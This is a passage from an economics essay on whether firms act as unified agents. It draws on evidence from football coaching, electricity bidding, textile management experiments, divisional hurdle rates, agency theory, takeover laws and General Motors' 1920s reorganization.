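If b is one cent, a large company that sells 1,000 megawatt-hours should ask for $10 above its cost, while a small one that sells 100 should ask for only $1 above. A small company's schedule should be nearly flat.

Companies with large stakes in the market came close to the profit-maximizing schedule. Smaller companies raised their asking prices much too steeply as the amount they sold increased, so they lost profitable sales. Suppose a small company can produce 100 megawatt-hours at $20 each, but its asking price starts at $20 and rises by 75 cents with every megawatt-hour. When the market price is $35, it sells only 20 megawatt-hours and makes a profit of $300. With a nearly flat schedule, it would sell all 100, lower the market price to $34.20 and make $1,420. The steep schedule also leaves consumers paying more, and another plant, whose power might cost $34 per megawatt-hour,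 has to generate the missing 80 megawatt-hours. This wastes $1,120 in fuel and other costs in an hour.

In an earlier working paper, *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Restructured Electricity Markets*, Hortacsu and Puller found that the cost of adjusting output, limits on transmission lines and collusion could not account for the steep schedules. They concluded that the size of the payoff matters. A company needs skilled people to work out good offers, and their salaries are about the same whether it sells the output of one plant or twenty. A small company may therefore earn more, after salaries, with a crude schedule. But the smaller companies moved closer to the benchmark over time, which suggests that part of the gap was due to inexperience.

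Competition in this market also didn't make power cheap. The large companies were good at maximizing profit, which they did partly by holding back power to keep prices up. This withholding and the small companies' lack of skill both raised the cost of generating the state's electricity.

In *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019) measured differences in strategic skill among Texas power companies. The usual benchmark is a Nash equilibrium, in which each company's offers are the best reply to everyone else's. They replaced it with a cognitive hierarchy, a model in which players reason about each other to different depths. Players at the lowest level ignore strategy, those one level up choose the best reply to them, and more sophisticated players choose the best reply to a mixture of the levels below. The study estimated each company's level and found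 that companies differed considerably in how far they departed from equilibrium, and that these departures raised the cost of producing power.

The model treats each company as one agent with a limited ability to think ahead, which seems fair for a small generator. A company with two plants would show disunity if it left its cheaper plant idle while running the more expensive one, because it would then be valuing the same power differently at each plant. Steep company-wide schedules are not evidence of this kind of disunity.

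### Cotton mills in India

Romer and the economists who studied Texas observed firms without intervening, but *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomized experiment that measured the effects of better management in large Indian textile firms. The experiment ran from 2008 to 2010 and involved 28 cotton-weaving plants belonging to 17 firms (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, *Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2018). A global consulting company gave free management advice to plants that the researchers chose at random, and the other plants served as a comparison.

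Plants that adopted the practices raised their productivity by 17 percent in the first year. They made better cloth, worked more efficiently and kept smaller stocks. Within three years the firms that received the advice had opened more plants. Because the researchers chose the plants at random, it is hard to argue that the better-managed ones were better to begin with. The sample is small, however, and all the firms were in one industry in one country.

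The mills could have learned much of what they needed from the ordinary practices of well-run factories elsewhere, whereas a football team had to solve a hard estimation problem to find the better choice. In *Does Management Matter?*, the working-paper version, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011) concluded that the owners had not already adopted the practices, despite the size of the gain, mainly because they lacked information. Many of the firms did not know that the practices existed, or did not realize how much difference they made.

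Competition did not remove the badly managed mills either. New firms found it hard to enter the industry, and good ones could not grow quickly because they had too few managers to run more plants. A mill that fell 17 percent behind a rival could therefore keep its customers and stay in business.

Nine years after the experiment, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) went back and found that the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. The plants were still well ahead of the comparison plants in management, and a 2018 working paper by Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues reported a lasting gap in performance as well. The size of that gap is less certain. Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials, reports a 26.7 percent rise in looms per employee, but Bloom and colleagues note in a brief that the increase in looms and the fall in workers were not statistically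 significant.

Practices had often spread from the plants in the experiment to other plants of the same firm, but few had spread to other firms. This weakens the selection argument, because successful firms could not grow fast enough for their methods to change the industry. The spread within firms gives some support to the idea that a firm acts as a single agent, since the new methods spread beyond the plants where the consultants taught them.

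Managers' reasons for dropping practices are less encouraging. Two of the most common were that managers had left and that directors had too little time. A practice that ends when one manager leaves depended more on that manager than on the firm. The directors' lack of time is a clear case of limited attention, one of the causes of disunity from the first section, and it left some plants without methods that the firm had already tried and found to work.

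### Ignorance, weak selection and disunity

Most of the losses in football, electricity and textiles came from firms that lacked knowledge or skill. A head coach who kicks from the 2-yard line may believe, along with his whole staff, that a touchdown attempt has little chance. The small generators lacked a skill and the mill owners lacked information. In each case, teaching the decision-maker could have improved the result without settling a dispute within the organization.

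Two parts of the evidence do suggest disunity within these organizations. A coach's interest in his reputation may differ from the owner's interest in winning, and the mills dropped some of the practices because too few people were responsible for keeping them. But neither problem explains most of the lost performance. The mills were already poorly run before any managers left, and fourth-down decisions improved while owners still hired coaches in much the same way.

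This gives little reason to expect competition to make organizations coherent. Competition selects firms on their total results, so a loss from two departments working against each other harms a firm's chances of survival no more than an equal loss from ignorance. Indian textile mills survived even though a year of better management could raise their productivity by 17 percent. They could presumably have survived an equally costly disagreement between the spinning shed and the sales office, as long as their rivals were no better off.

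Disunity may even last longer than mistakes do. Nobody on a football team gains from a bad fourth-down decision, so once a coach is convinced, he can decide differently on the next fourth down. When two departments value the same dollar differently, one of them usually benefits from the difference and has reason to defend it.

Coaches also had an unusual advantage, because fourth-down decisions are public, frequent and similar enough for an outsider with a computer to check them the same evening. Even so, the league took about 40 years to change generally after the first systematic criticism. When a company spends money in one division at a worse return than it turns down in another, there is no such public record. The evidence is in its internal budgets, and the people who could compare them are often the ones who drew them up.

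## How companies choose investments across their divisions

Listed American companies report sales, assets and capital spending for each line of business. Economists can see from these reports where the money went, but they can't see internal budgets or which projects head office turned down.

### One standard for projects of different risk

A united company would apply one standard to all its projects. The usual standard is the cost of capital, the return the company's investors could earn elsewhere at the same risk. Investors expect more from riskier investments, so a consistent company needs a different minimum return, or hurdle rate, for each level of risk. A company that owns water pipes and a film studio might require a 7 percent return from pipes and 13 percent from films.

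Suppose a company should discount its water division's projects at 7 percent and its film studio's at 13 percent, but uses 10 percent for both. Each division proposes a $100 million project. The water project would earn 9 percent a year indefinitely and the film project 11 percent, so the company rejects the first and accepts the second. At the correct rates, the water project is worth 9 / 0.07, or about $129 million, and the film project is worth 11 / 0.13, or about $85 million. The company has passed up a gain of $29 million and taken a loss of $15 million. The film project is also a dominated choice, because the company could have spent the same $100 million on shares in other studios, taken the same risk and expected $2 million more a year.

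Finance textbooks warn against using one discount rate for all of a company's investments, but surveys of managers find that most companies do. Krüger, Landier and Thesmar (2015), in *The WACC Fallacy*, tested whether this changes where companies invest. (WACC is the weighted average cost of capital, the average return that a company's lenders and shareholders require.) They used records from 1987 to 2007 on about 750 American companies a year that operated in more than one industry. The average company made 73 percent of its sales in its largest division.

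They measured each division's risk by its industry's beta, which describes how strongly the industry's value moves with the stock market. Then they compared each smaller division's beta with that of the company's main division. If every division used its own discount rate, the main division's risk would not affect how much the others invested.

Smaller divisions invested more when they were riskier than the company's main business, and less when they were safer. A gap in beta of 0.35, about one standard deviation, changes the correct discount rate by roughly 1.4 percentage points. A division that much riskier than the main one invested an extra 0.6 percent of its assets a year, about a tenth more than the average division.

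The effect was twice as large in the fastest-growing industries as in the slowest. This is expected, because using too low a discount rate overstates a project's value more when its payments grow faster. A project that pays $1 a year forever is worth $10 at a discount rate of 10 percent and $12.50 at 8 percent, an overstatement of 25 percent. If the payments grow by 4 percent a year, the values are $16.67 and $25, an overstatement of 50 percent.

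Krüger and colleagues estimated the cost from 6,366 takeovers in which the buyer and the target were in different industries. A buyer from a safe industry that applies its own low discount rate to a risky target will tend to pay too much. When companies announced such deals, they lost about 0.8 percent of their market value relative to other buyers, or $16 million per deal. That is 8 percent of the price of the average target. The estimate depends on investors not making the same mistake.

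Limited attention explains much of this bias. The bias was weaker where a mistake would cost more, as in larger divisions and in companies whose divisions differed widely in risk. It was also weaker where the chief executive owned more than 1 percent of the shares, and it faded after 1996. Krüger and colleagues also considered conflicting goals as an explanation. A risky main division gains if the whole company uses its high discount rate, because the safer divisions then invest less and leave it more cash. The bias was clearer where the main division was the riskier one, but the difference was too small to settle whether conflicting goals contribute to it.

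A single rate may also limit lobbying within the company. If head office set a rate for each division, every division head would have a reason to argue that his business was safe.

### Hurdle rates that stay where they are

Companies also have to set a hurdle rate, the minimum return they require from a new investment. *Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) uses figures that listed companies gave in conference calls with investors, drawn from 74,000 paragraphs of calls held between 2002 and 2021. The average hurdle rate was 15.7 percent, while companies put their own cost of capital at 8.4 percent on average. In 2014 the software company Intuit gave its cost of capital as 9 to 9.5 percent and its hurdle rate as 15 percent. By those figures it would have turned down a project returning 12 percent, which is more than its investors could have earned elsewhere at the same risk.

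Part of the gap arises because many companies leave some head-office costs out of their project forecasts and raise the hurdle rate to compensate. Among companies that clearly counted all such costs, the average hurdle rate was 11.5 percent, so the real gap is probably closer to 3 percentage points than 7.

Hurdle rates also follow the cost of capital slowly. Gormsen and Huber found that when a company's cost of capital changed by one percentage point, its hurdle rate on average did not change within two years. It had moved by about 0.25 points after three or four years, and by about 0.6 after twelve or more. Managers knew their costs had changed, since around 70 percent of companies reported a different cost of capital within two years, but fewer than 20 percent reported a different hurdle rate. In the United States, the gap between the two rates widened by about 2.5 points between 2002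 and 2021. For each extra point of gap, a company's investment the next year was lower by about 0.8 percent of its capital.

If a company's stated goal is to make investors richer, a high hurdle rate applied equally to every division fails to serve that goal, though it doesn't set the divisions against each other. Many managers told investors that a stable hurdle prevents empire building, meaning growth that benefits the managers who run a business more than its owners. Head office would not need that protection if division managers shared its goal. But a united company could also have a reason to set a high hurdle. If a factory can't be sold once it is built, waiting for better information has some value, so a project should have to earn more than the cost of capital before the company gives up the chance to wait. Gormsen and Huber found that increases in risk raised hurdle rates more at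 companies whose assets are hard to resell.

Competition seems to limit mistakes more here than it did for fourth downs or weaving. Companies with little market power hardly widened the gap after 2002, and most of the increase came from companies with more of it. A company can keep an old rule for twenty years if it has no close rivals to take business from it when it turns down projects.

### How divisions share the money

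In a company with several divisions, head office collects the cash that the divisions earn and decides which of them may spend it. Economists call this an internal capital market. Head office should allocate the cash well, because it knows more about its businesses than outside investors do. Suppose it has $100 million to allocate, and one division could earn 20 percent on up to $80 million while another could earn 8 percent on any amount. If head office funds the better division first, the company makes $17.6 million a year. If it gives each division half, the company makes $14 million.

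A united company would also fund a division according to its prospects, regardless of what the other divisions earned that year. Lamont (1997) tested this in *Cash Flow and Investment* by studying 39 non-oil units of 26 companies with large oil businesses when oil prices collapsed in 1986. The companies sharply cut investment in these units relative to the typical firm in each unit's industry. The cuts fell mainly on units that the rest of the company had subsidized in 1985.

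Lamont argued that outside finance costs more than a company's own cash, so a company that loses oil revenue has to save in every division. Calvin Schnure, an economist at the Federal Reserve, disputed this in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment* (1997). He found that total cash flow had risen in 1986 at six of the 26 companies. DuPont's rose by more than $750 million, yet it cut capital spending by $309 million. Together, the companies held $31.5 billion in cash and securities, a quarter more than the year before, and more than half of them bought back their own shares. Schnure also doubted that the non-oil units had been overfunded in 1985. Only 5 of the 39 units had invested more than their pretax income, compared with 69 percent of firms in the same industries.

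Schnure makes a strong case that a shortage of cash did not force the cuts, but that doesn't show that a company acting as a single agent would have made them. He thought the companies had run out of good projects. However, Lamont had compared each unit with its own industry, where other firms presumably had similar projects. The same pattern would appear if a head office with plenty of cash told every unit to save after a bad year for oil.

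Hyun-Han Shin and René Stulz found that investment by a conglomerate's smallest division depended on how much cash the other divisions earned, and that companies did not direct more money to divisions in more promising industries. They called this bureaucratic rigidity because each division's share of the budget tended to stay the same. In *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II*, Scharfstein (1998) studied 165 conglomerates as they were in 1979 and found that divisions in promising industries invested less than independent firms in the same industry, while divisions in poor industries invested more. Scharfstein called this leveling a kind of socialism. It was most pronounced in companies whose managers owned little stock.

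Rajan, Servaes and Zingales (2000), in *The Cost of Diversity*, attributed the leveling to power struggles inside the firm. In their model, money flows to the divisions with the best opportunities when divisions have similar resources and prospects, but it can flow to the least efficient division when they differ widely. For example, the managers of a weak division have the most to gain from lobbying, and a strong division may prefer projects whose profits it won't have to share. As the model predicted, among American companies from 1979 to 1993, those with more dissimilar divisions allocated their money worse and had lower market values relative to similar single-industry firms. On average, diversified firms were worth 9.6 percent less, according to NBER's *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment*.

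The comparison with single-industry firms has a serious weakness, because the two kinds of company differ in other ways. In the data that Krüger and colleagues used, single-industry firms were younger, smaller and faster-growing, and investors valued them at 1.8 times the book value of their assets, against 1.5 for conglomerates. A company may diversify because its original business has poor prospects, in which case its value was low before it diversified. A division also has no share price, so economists have to estimate its opportunities from those of independent firms in its industry. But if a conglomerate owns a weak pharmaceutical business in a booming industry, it is right to invest less in that business than rivals invest in theirs. Maksimovic and Phillips argued in 2002 that conglomerates invest according to how productive their divisions are, as a well-run company would.

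This objection weakens the evidence from the 9.6 percent discount more than the evidence on hurdle rates. Krüger and colleagues got their result by comparing divisions within the same company and controlling for each industry's conditions in each year. A weak pharmaceutical division might well warrant less investment, but the amount shouldn't depend on whether its parent company mainly sells electricity or computer chips.

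### Ten managers and ten gambles

A company can also go wrong when all its managers are equally cautious. Suppose each of ten managers can invest in a project with an even chance of gaining $2 million or losing $1 million. Each project gains $500,000 on average, but a cautious manager might well refuse it to avoid the risk of having to report a loss.

If the ten projects are independent and the company takes them all, it gains $5 million on average. It loses money only if seven or more projects fail, which happens with probability

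(120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 17 percent.

Most of those losses are only $1 million, the result when exactly seven projects fail. The chance of losing more than that is about 5.5 percent, and the chance that all ten fail is about one in a thousand. The typical spread of results (the standard deviation) is three times the average gain for one project and slightly less than the average gain for ten. With a hundred projects, the chance of any overall loss is far below 1 percent. If all ten managers refuse, each avoids a risk that would hardly have mattered to the company, and the company gives up an average gain of $5 million.

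Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, attributed such caution to a tendency to treat every decision as unique, which keeps people from noticing how the risks of many decisions would average out. In McKinsey's *Overcoming a bias against risk*, Koller, Lovallo and Williams found that people in organizations are about equally averse to risk whatever the size of the investment, although only a large loss could put the company in financial distress.

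Managers turn down favorable risky projects partly because they misunderstand the odds. *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake* (Rabin and Bazerman, 2019) describes an experiment in which Benartzi and Thaler offered undergraduates a package of 150 favorable gambles. The chance of losing money on the package was 1 in 300, but the students put it at 1 in 4 on average, and only 49 percent accepted. When the researchers showed them a picture of the possible results, 90 percent accepted. A manager may also understand the odds and still refuse a project, because he is responsible for only one of the company's ten projects and his career may suffer if it fails. This is an agency cost, a loss that arises when someone acts for another with different interests, and teaching him probability would not remove it.

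Managers do even more damage when some are cautious and others reckless. Rabin and Bazerman use a pair of questions that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman put to subjects in 1986. In the version here, a company's profitable division faces one of the choices and its struggling division the other:

| | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Profitable division | gain $240,000 for certain | 25% chance of gaining $1,000,000, otherwise nothing |
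| Struggling division | lose $750,000 for certain | 75% chance of losing $1,000,000, otherwise nothing |

Most people avoid risk when choosing between gains and take risks to avoid losses. Among the original subjects, who each answered both questions, 84 percent took the sure gain and 87 percent took the risky loss. If one division takes the sure gain and the other takes the risky loss, the company has a 25 percent chance of gaining $240,000 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760,000. If they instead take the risky gain and the sure loss, it has a 25 percent chance of gaining $250,000 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750,000, which is $10,000 better in either case. When Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker offered people the two combinations side by side, nobody chose the worse one. Rabin and Bazerman expect organizations to be more prone to this mistake than individuals, because an organization's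 members differ in temperament and incentives. That is plausible, but the experiments tested individuals.

Pooling projects does not remove the risks they share. If all ten projects depend on the price of oil, they may all fail together, and the company has an even chance of losing $10 million. Beta measures this kind of risk, which remains even when investors spread their money over the whole market. A well-run company would therefore require higher returns from projects whose risks move with the economy, and ignore most of the small risks specific to one project. The evidence suggests that at many companies, head office instead applies one required rate of return regardless of beta, while managers turn down projects for fear of an isolated failure.

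Head office could correct part of this by reviewing proposals in batches and judging managers on the whole batch. But it can only approve proposals it receives, and a manager who fears a failure may never submit his.

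## What managers did when takeover threats weakened

A manager who keeps a good but risky project to himself protects his career at the owners' expense. Economists study this behavior with agency theory, which deals with decisions that one person makes on behalf of another. The theory assumes that everyone in a company maximizes something, and it explains why the company as a whole often doesn't. In the 1980s, many American states passed laws that made it harder to take over a company against its managers' wishes. Economists used these laws to find out what managers do when takeovers threaten them less.

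### What a perk costs the person who takes it

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) begins with a manager who owns his whole company. Suppose he can spend $1 of the company's money on a grander office, which does nothing for the business and is worth 60 cents to him. As sole owner he would pay the full dollar, so he declines. If he has sold half the shares, the office costs him only 50 cents, so he takes it. He gains 10 cents and the other shareholders lose 50 cents, for a net loss of 40 cents.

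A manager who owns a fraction α of the shares will take any perk worth more than α dollars to him per dollar of cost. Suppose a hundred perks are available at $1 each, and their values to him are spread evenly between $0 and $1. If he owns 95 percent of the company, he takes about five, which together cost about 12 cents more than they are worth to him. If he owns half, he takes fifty and wastes $12.50. Selling ten times as many shares, 50 percent instead of 5, makes the waste a hundred times as large.

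Jensen and Meckling thought that a bigger problem than perks was probably that a manager with a small stake would stop looking for profitable ventures, because finding them and learning new technologies takes effort. Suppose a venture would earn the company $1 million, and the manager would pay $20,000 to avoid the worry and lost evenings it would bring. A manager who owned more than 2 percent of the company would go ahead. A manager with 1 percent would gain only $10,000, so he would pass up the venture and nobody else would learn of it.

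Debt can reverse a company's ranking of two projects. Suppose one project pays $110 for certain and another has an even chance of paying $200 or nothing. An owner without debts prefers the first, which is worth $10 more on average. If his company already owes $100 and lenders can't touch his personal wealth, he keeps $10 from the safe project but $50 on average from the risky one, so he prefers the risky one. Lenders can foresee this, which is why, as Jensen and Meckling remarked, nobody lends $100 million to a firm whose owner has put in $10,000.

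### Who pays for watching the manager

Outside shareholders can also foresee perks such as a grand office. Suppose a company would be worth $1,000,000 if its founder took no perks, but after selling half of it he would take perks that cost the company $100,000 and are worth $60,000 to him. Buyers who expect this pay $450,000 for their half instead of $500,000. The founder then has $450,000 in cash and $450,000 in shares, so he bears the whole $100,000 fall in the company's value, and the perks make up for only $60,000 of it.

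The founder therefore has a reason to let others restrain him. If an audit costing $10,000 would cut his perks to $30,000, the company would be worth $960,000. He would gain $60,000 and give up perks he values at $42,000. Shareholders can pay for such *monitoring*, which includes audits, budget limits and pay tied to results. A manager can also pay to restrict himself, for example by signing away the right to make certain decisions, which Jensen and Meckling called *bonding*. They defined agency costs as the sum of what both sides spend on these measures and the loss that remains despite them.

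Jensen and Meckling argued that a company with agency costs may still be as well arranged as anyone can make it, because removing the remaining loss would cost more than it saved. They compared calling such a company inefficient to calling the world inefficient because iron ore isn't free. They described a firm as a legal fiction that connects many contracts between individuals, not as a single agent, and compared its behavior to that of a market. They observed that few people think of the wheat market as a person with intentions, but many make that mistake about organizations.

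The founder bears the loss only if buyers foresee it. If later managers turn out worse than buyers expected, or a new law makes them harder to dismiss, whoever owns the shares at the time bears the loss.

### Why teams shirk

Jensen and Meckling argued that agency costs arise in any cooperative effort, such as writing their paper together, even when no one is in charge of anyone else. In 1982 the economist Bengt Holmström worked out how these costs arise in a team whose members all want it to do well.

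Suppose five consultants share a fee equally. An extra hour of work by any of them adds $100 to the fee and takes effort and free time that the person values at $60. If all five worked an extra hour, each would receive another $100 and be $40 better off. But each gets only $20 from their own hour, so none of them works it. The team's choice is therefore worse, by every member's standards, than everyone working the extra hour.

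In general, if member i receives a share sᵢ of what the team produces, he works until

sᵢ × (output from one more hour) = (cost to him of that hour).

The best result for the team requires the same equation without sᵢ, so every member's share would have to be 1. But the shares must add up to 1, so this is impossible with two or more members. Holmström proved that more complicated ways of dividing the money generally fail too when only total output is visible and the members always divide all of it among themselves.

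Holmström's solution was to bring in an outsider who keeps the money if the team misses its target. If the consultants are paid only if all five extra hours are worked, each would lose his whole fee by going home early. Holmström saw this as one reason for a firm to have owners who don't work in it. But the outsider profits when somebody fails, and bad luck can leave a hardworking team with nothing. Members are tempted to shirk only because each bears the burden of his own effort alone, which may not be true of AI agents that have no private pay or free time.

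### What a sales target leaves out

Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that paying for results can make a worker's decisions worse when only some of the results can be measured. Suppose a bank employee divides 40 hours a week between opening new accounts, which the bank can count, and helping existing customers, which it can't. On a fixed salary she doesn't mind which she does, so she follows her manager's advice and spends 20 hours on each. If the bank then offers a bonus for each new account, only selling raises her pay, so even a small bonus is enough to move all 40 hours to selling.

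The best contract may therefore be a plain salary, even though the bank can count new accounts perfectly, if the employee will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Otherwise, the bank can divide the job and pay one person for sales and another a salary for looking after customers.

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, set demanding sales targets for its branch employees and urged them to sell eight products to every household. Employees met the targets partly by opening accounts that customers had never asked for. In September 2016, regulators fined the bank $185 million. By then, a review had found about two million deposit and credit card accounts that employees might have opened without permission, on which customers had paid only a few million dollars in fees. The bank had also dismissed about 5,300 people over five years. It later raised its count of suspect accounts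 to about 3.5 million, and in 2020 it paid $3 billion to settle federal criminal and civil investigations.

This case is more extreme than the one Holmström and Milgrom modeled, because the employees faked the measured result as well as neglecting the unmeasured one. Bonuses were only part of the pressure, since many employees also feared for their jobs. The bank was fairly united in one sense. Thousands of employees in different states worked toward the same number, so a check for equal trade-offs between branches might have found little wrong. But the number was a poor substitute for the bank's stated goal of serving its customers, and for the profit it hoped to make from them.

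### The laws of the 1980s

Jensen and Meckling wrote that the possibility of someone else buying the company also restrains managers. Suppose a company's shares trade at $80 because its managers keep unprofitable factories open, but would be worth $100 under better management. A buyer can offer $90 a share, replace the managers and make $10 a share. In a hostile takeover, the buyer makes this offer to the shareholders against the managers' wishes. Managers who want to keep their jobs therefore have a reason to close the factories before anyone bids.

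Between the mid-1980s and the early 1990s, dozens of states passed business combination laws, which made a hostile buyer wait before selling off or merging the company's assets. The delay hurts buyers who borrow to pay for the shares and plan to repay the loans by selling parts of the company. A state's law covers companies incorporated there, wherever their factories are. Two factories in the same Ohio town might therefore belong to companies under different laws, so economists can separate the effect of a law from that of a local recession.

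Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used records of individual plants to study what changed after laws weakened takeover threats. Wages rose, especially for white-collar workers. Companies closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones. Productivity and profitability fell.

Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that many managers may prefer a quiet life, whereas economists had often suspected them of empire building, which would lead them to open too many plants. The conclusion fits Jensen and Meckling's worry that managers will avoid ventures that take too much trouble. Closing a plant means confronting its workers, opening one means months of extra work, and paying people more makes the office and the annual negotiations more pleasant.

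The fall in productivity makes it less likely that these changes benefited shareholders. Higher wages could have helped them by attracting better workers, and some defenders of the laws argued that managers who didn't fear a bid could invest for the long term. In that case, productivity should eventually have risen, and companies should have opened more plants. The laws also didn't change the plants themselves, so a sole owner who managed his own company would have closed the same ones before and after. If the laws caused the change, the goals of managers must have influenced these decisions alongside those of owners.

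### Industries with and without close rivals

Giroud and Mueller (2010), in *Does corporate governance matter in competitive industries?*, used the same laws to test whether competition can substitute for the threat of a takeover. After a business combination law, companies' operating performance fell significantly in industries with little competition but didn't change significantly in competitive ones. In the less competitive industries, wages and spending on overhead and other inputs rose, which is consistent with managers preferring a quiet life.

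A company that makes 20 cents of profit on each dollar of sales can let its costs rise by 3 cents and still look healthy. If competition has left it with a margin of 2 cents, the same rise causes a loss, and the managers may lose their jobs through bankruptcy instead of a takeover. The result also resembles the evidence on hurdle rates, which drifted away from the cost of capital mostly at companies with market power.

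The timing of the takeover laws may reconcile this finding with Jensen and Meckling's claim that competition doesn't remove agency costs. They argued that a company won't lose its customers to rivals that waste as much as it does, and that the owners of a monopoly gain as much from watching their managers as any other owners. But the states passed their laws in different years, so a newly protected company often had rivals whose managers still had to fear a bid, and those rivals could undercut it if it let its costs rise. If every company in an industry had become safe from takeovers on the same day, all their costs might have risen together without any of them losing business.

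Giroud and Mueller (2007), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, a draft of the same study, interpreted the results as support for Alchian and Friedman's strong claim that competition selects firms that maximize profit. In the published article, they claim only that competition reduces managerial slack. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, since the study compared companies before and after a law and could not show how far they were from maximizing profit before the law.

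### Whether the laws changed anything

Both studies assume that a business combination law made managers noticeably safer from takeovers. More than 40 other papers used business combination and similar laws in the same way, to study topics from cash holdings to patents. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, argue that the effect of such a law depends on the protections a company's managers already had, and that ignoring this can change a study's conclusions.

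Their example is Massachusetts, whose history they trace in a draft of the article, Karpoff and Wittry (2015), *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*:

| Date | Event | Managers' protection |
|---|---|---|
| May 1976 | Massachusetts adopts its first anti-takeover law | strong |
| June 1982 | The Supreme Court strikes down a similar law in Illinois | mostly gone |
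| July 1987 | Massachusetts passes a law that can take away a large buyer's votes | partly restored |
| July 1989 | Massachusetts passes a business combination law | perhaps slightly stronger |

The early laws made bidders reveal their plans days or weeks in advance, let state officials delay an offer through hearings, and in some cases threatened the bidder's managers with prison. Bertrand and Mullainathan's data begin in 1976, and their comparison treats Massachusetts managers as exposed to takeovers until July 1989. For nearly half of that period, however, those managers were better protected than at any later time. Such earlier protection was common. Of the companies in a standard database that came under business combination laws, 90 percent had previously been under laws of the older kind.

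Many companies also had defenses of their own. One is the poison pill, which lets every shareholder except a hostile buyer purchase new shares cheaply once the buyer's stake passes some limit. The buyer's stake shrinks, and the takeover becomes far more expensive. Delaware's highest court approved the device in 1985, and several other states authorized it by law. Affected companies' shares fell by about 0.5 percent on average on news of a business combination law and by about 1.1 percent on news of a poison pill law. Share prices barely moved at companies that already had their own defenses, as one would expect if a new law gave them no extra protection.

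Karpoff and Wittry then repeated the main tests of eight earlier studies, which covered seven outcomes such as return on assets, capital spending and debt. At first they too found that business combination laws had significant effects. After they controlled for the other laws, the court rulings and companies' own defenses, the effects on four of the seven outcomes were no longer significant. Performance fell after poison pill laws instead. For five outcomes, the effect of business combination laws came mainly from companies that had lobbied for them. Managers who lobby for protection may already be planning to let costs rise, or may know that bad results are coming, so the law may not have caused what followed at those companies.

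Karpoff and Wittry think economists can still use these laws as a test if they take the legal history into account. *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much* is more pessimistic, summarizing a later analysis that found little evidence of any consistent effect on companies, even from poison pill laws. That analysis used a newer statistical method designed for laws that states pass in different years. Older methods can give wrong results for such laws because they sometimes compare companies that have just come under a law with companies already under it. The proposed reason for the weak effects is that a board can adopt a poison pill within days of a hostile bid, so a company without a pill is nearly as well defended as one that has it. Lawyers call this unused defense a shadow pill.

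### How much competition can cure

The case that secure managers prefer a quiet life is much weaker than it was in 2003. Karpoff and Wittry's replications did not cover wages or plant closings, so Bertrand and Mullainathan's findings on those outcomes, which are their most distinctive, may hold up better than the findings on profits. But the wage and plant-closing findings rely on the same laws and on data from the same years. It is still reasonable to believe that secure managers avoid trouble, since much other evidence about managers points that way, but studies of the 1980s laws no longer give a trustworthy estimate of how much this costs shareholders.

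Giroud and Mueller's result has the same problem. If the laws barely changed the risk of a takeover, performance should not have fallen in either kind of industry, and the difference between them needs another explanation. A law with no effect would be unlikely to produce such a clear contrast by itself. But industries with little competition differ from others in many ways, including their size, age and unions, and some of those differences could have affected performance in the same years for reasons unrelated to the laws. The states also chose when to pass the laws, and nobody assigned companies to competitive industries at random.

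If the result is right, competition limits how far managers can pursue a quiet life, which makes it a partial substitute for the threat of a takeover. But competition doesn't necessarily give managers and owners the same goal. A company with thin margins may keep its costs down because its managers want what the owners want, because the owners pay for close supervision, or because the managers fear bankruptcy, and studies of profits and wages don't show which. The reason would matter once competition eased, because managers who had acted only out of fear would stop closing bad plants.

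## How General Motors got its divisions to pursue one goal

Managers whose jobs are secure may pursue their own goals, and competition only sometimes stops them. Owners can also redesign a company so that its managers' decisions fit together. The American carmaker General Motors (GM) tried this in the 1920s, and other large companies later copied its design.

### Too many parts in 1920

William Durant, GM's founder, had assembled the company from separate carmakers and parts suppliers. Donaldson Brown, who ran GM's finances from 1921, recalled in a 1957 interview that the managers of these businesses still "walked around like owners and operators" (quoted in Link 2013, *Politics or Efficiency?*).

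GM planned to produce 36 percent more in 1920 than the year before. Experts inside the company warned against holding more than $150 million of inventory, meaning materials, parts and unfinished or unsold cars. According to Old Cars Weekly's *GM survived 1920 despite flamboyant leadership*, inventory reached $168 million in April, $185 million in June and $209 million in October, when car sales were already weak. Division managers had little reason to hold back, because their division lost sales if it ran out of parts, while the money tied up in excess parts belonged to the whole company.

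Alarmed shareholders led by Pierre du Pont forced Durant out that year. His family's chemical company, Du Pont, owned a large stake in GM. Pierre du Pont became president and adopted an organization plan that Alfred Sloan, a GM executive, had written. Sloan took over in 1923 and, according to Time's *Autos*, ran the company for nearly 30 years.

Sloan's plan made GM a multidivisional firm, in which each division, such as Buick or Chevrolet, had its own products and earned its own profit. A head office judged the divisions, allocated capital among them and planned for the company as a whole. Most large companies at the time instead had one department for all manufacturing and another for all sales. Neither department earned its own profit, so head office couldn't easily tell whether its manager was doing everything possible for the company. Johnson (1978) notes in *Management Accounting in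 an Early Multidivisional Organization* that top managers in companies organized by department often put up with overstaffing and other slack to keep the departments cooperating.

### Returns, forecasts and price ranges

Sloan and Brown judged divisions by their return on investment, which is a year's profit divided by the capital used to earn it. GM aimed for 20 percent for the whole company at "standard volume", a normal level of output over good years and bad. Brown worked out the price at which a car would earn the target return at that volume. Let S be a division's yearly sales in dollars and C its factory costs. Suppose it needs capital of a dollars for each dollar of sales and b for each dollar of factory cost, and spends a fraction c of its sales on selling. Its capital is then aS + bC and its profit is S − C − cS. Setting the profit equal to the target return r times the capital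 gives

S / C = (1 + rb) / (1 − c − ra).

If r is 20 percent, a is 0.1, b is 0.4 and c is 0.08, the ratio is 1.08 / 0.9, or 1.2. A car that costs $500 to make at standard volume should sell for $600. Competition could still force the actual price above or below $600, but head office could now judge every division's proposal by the same standard.

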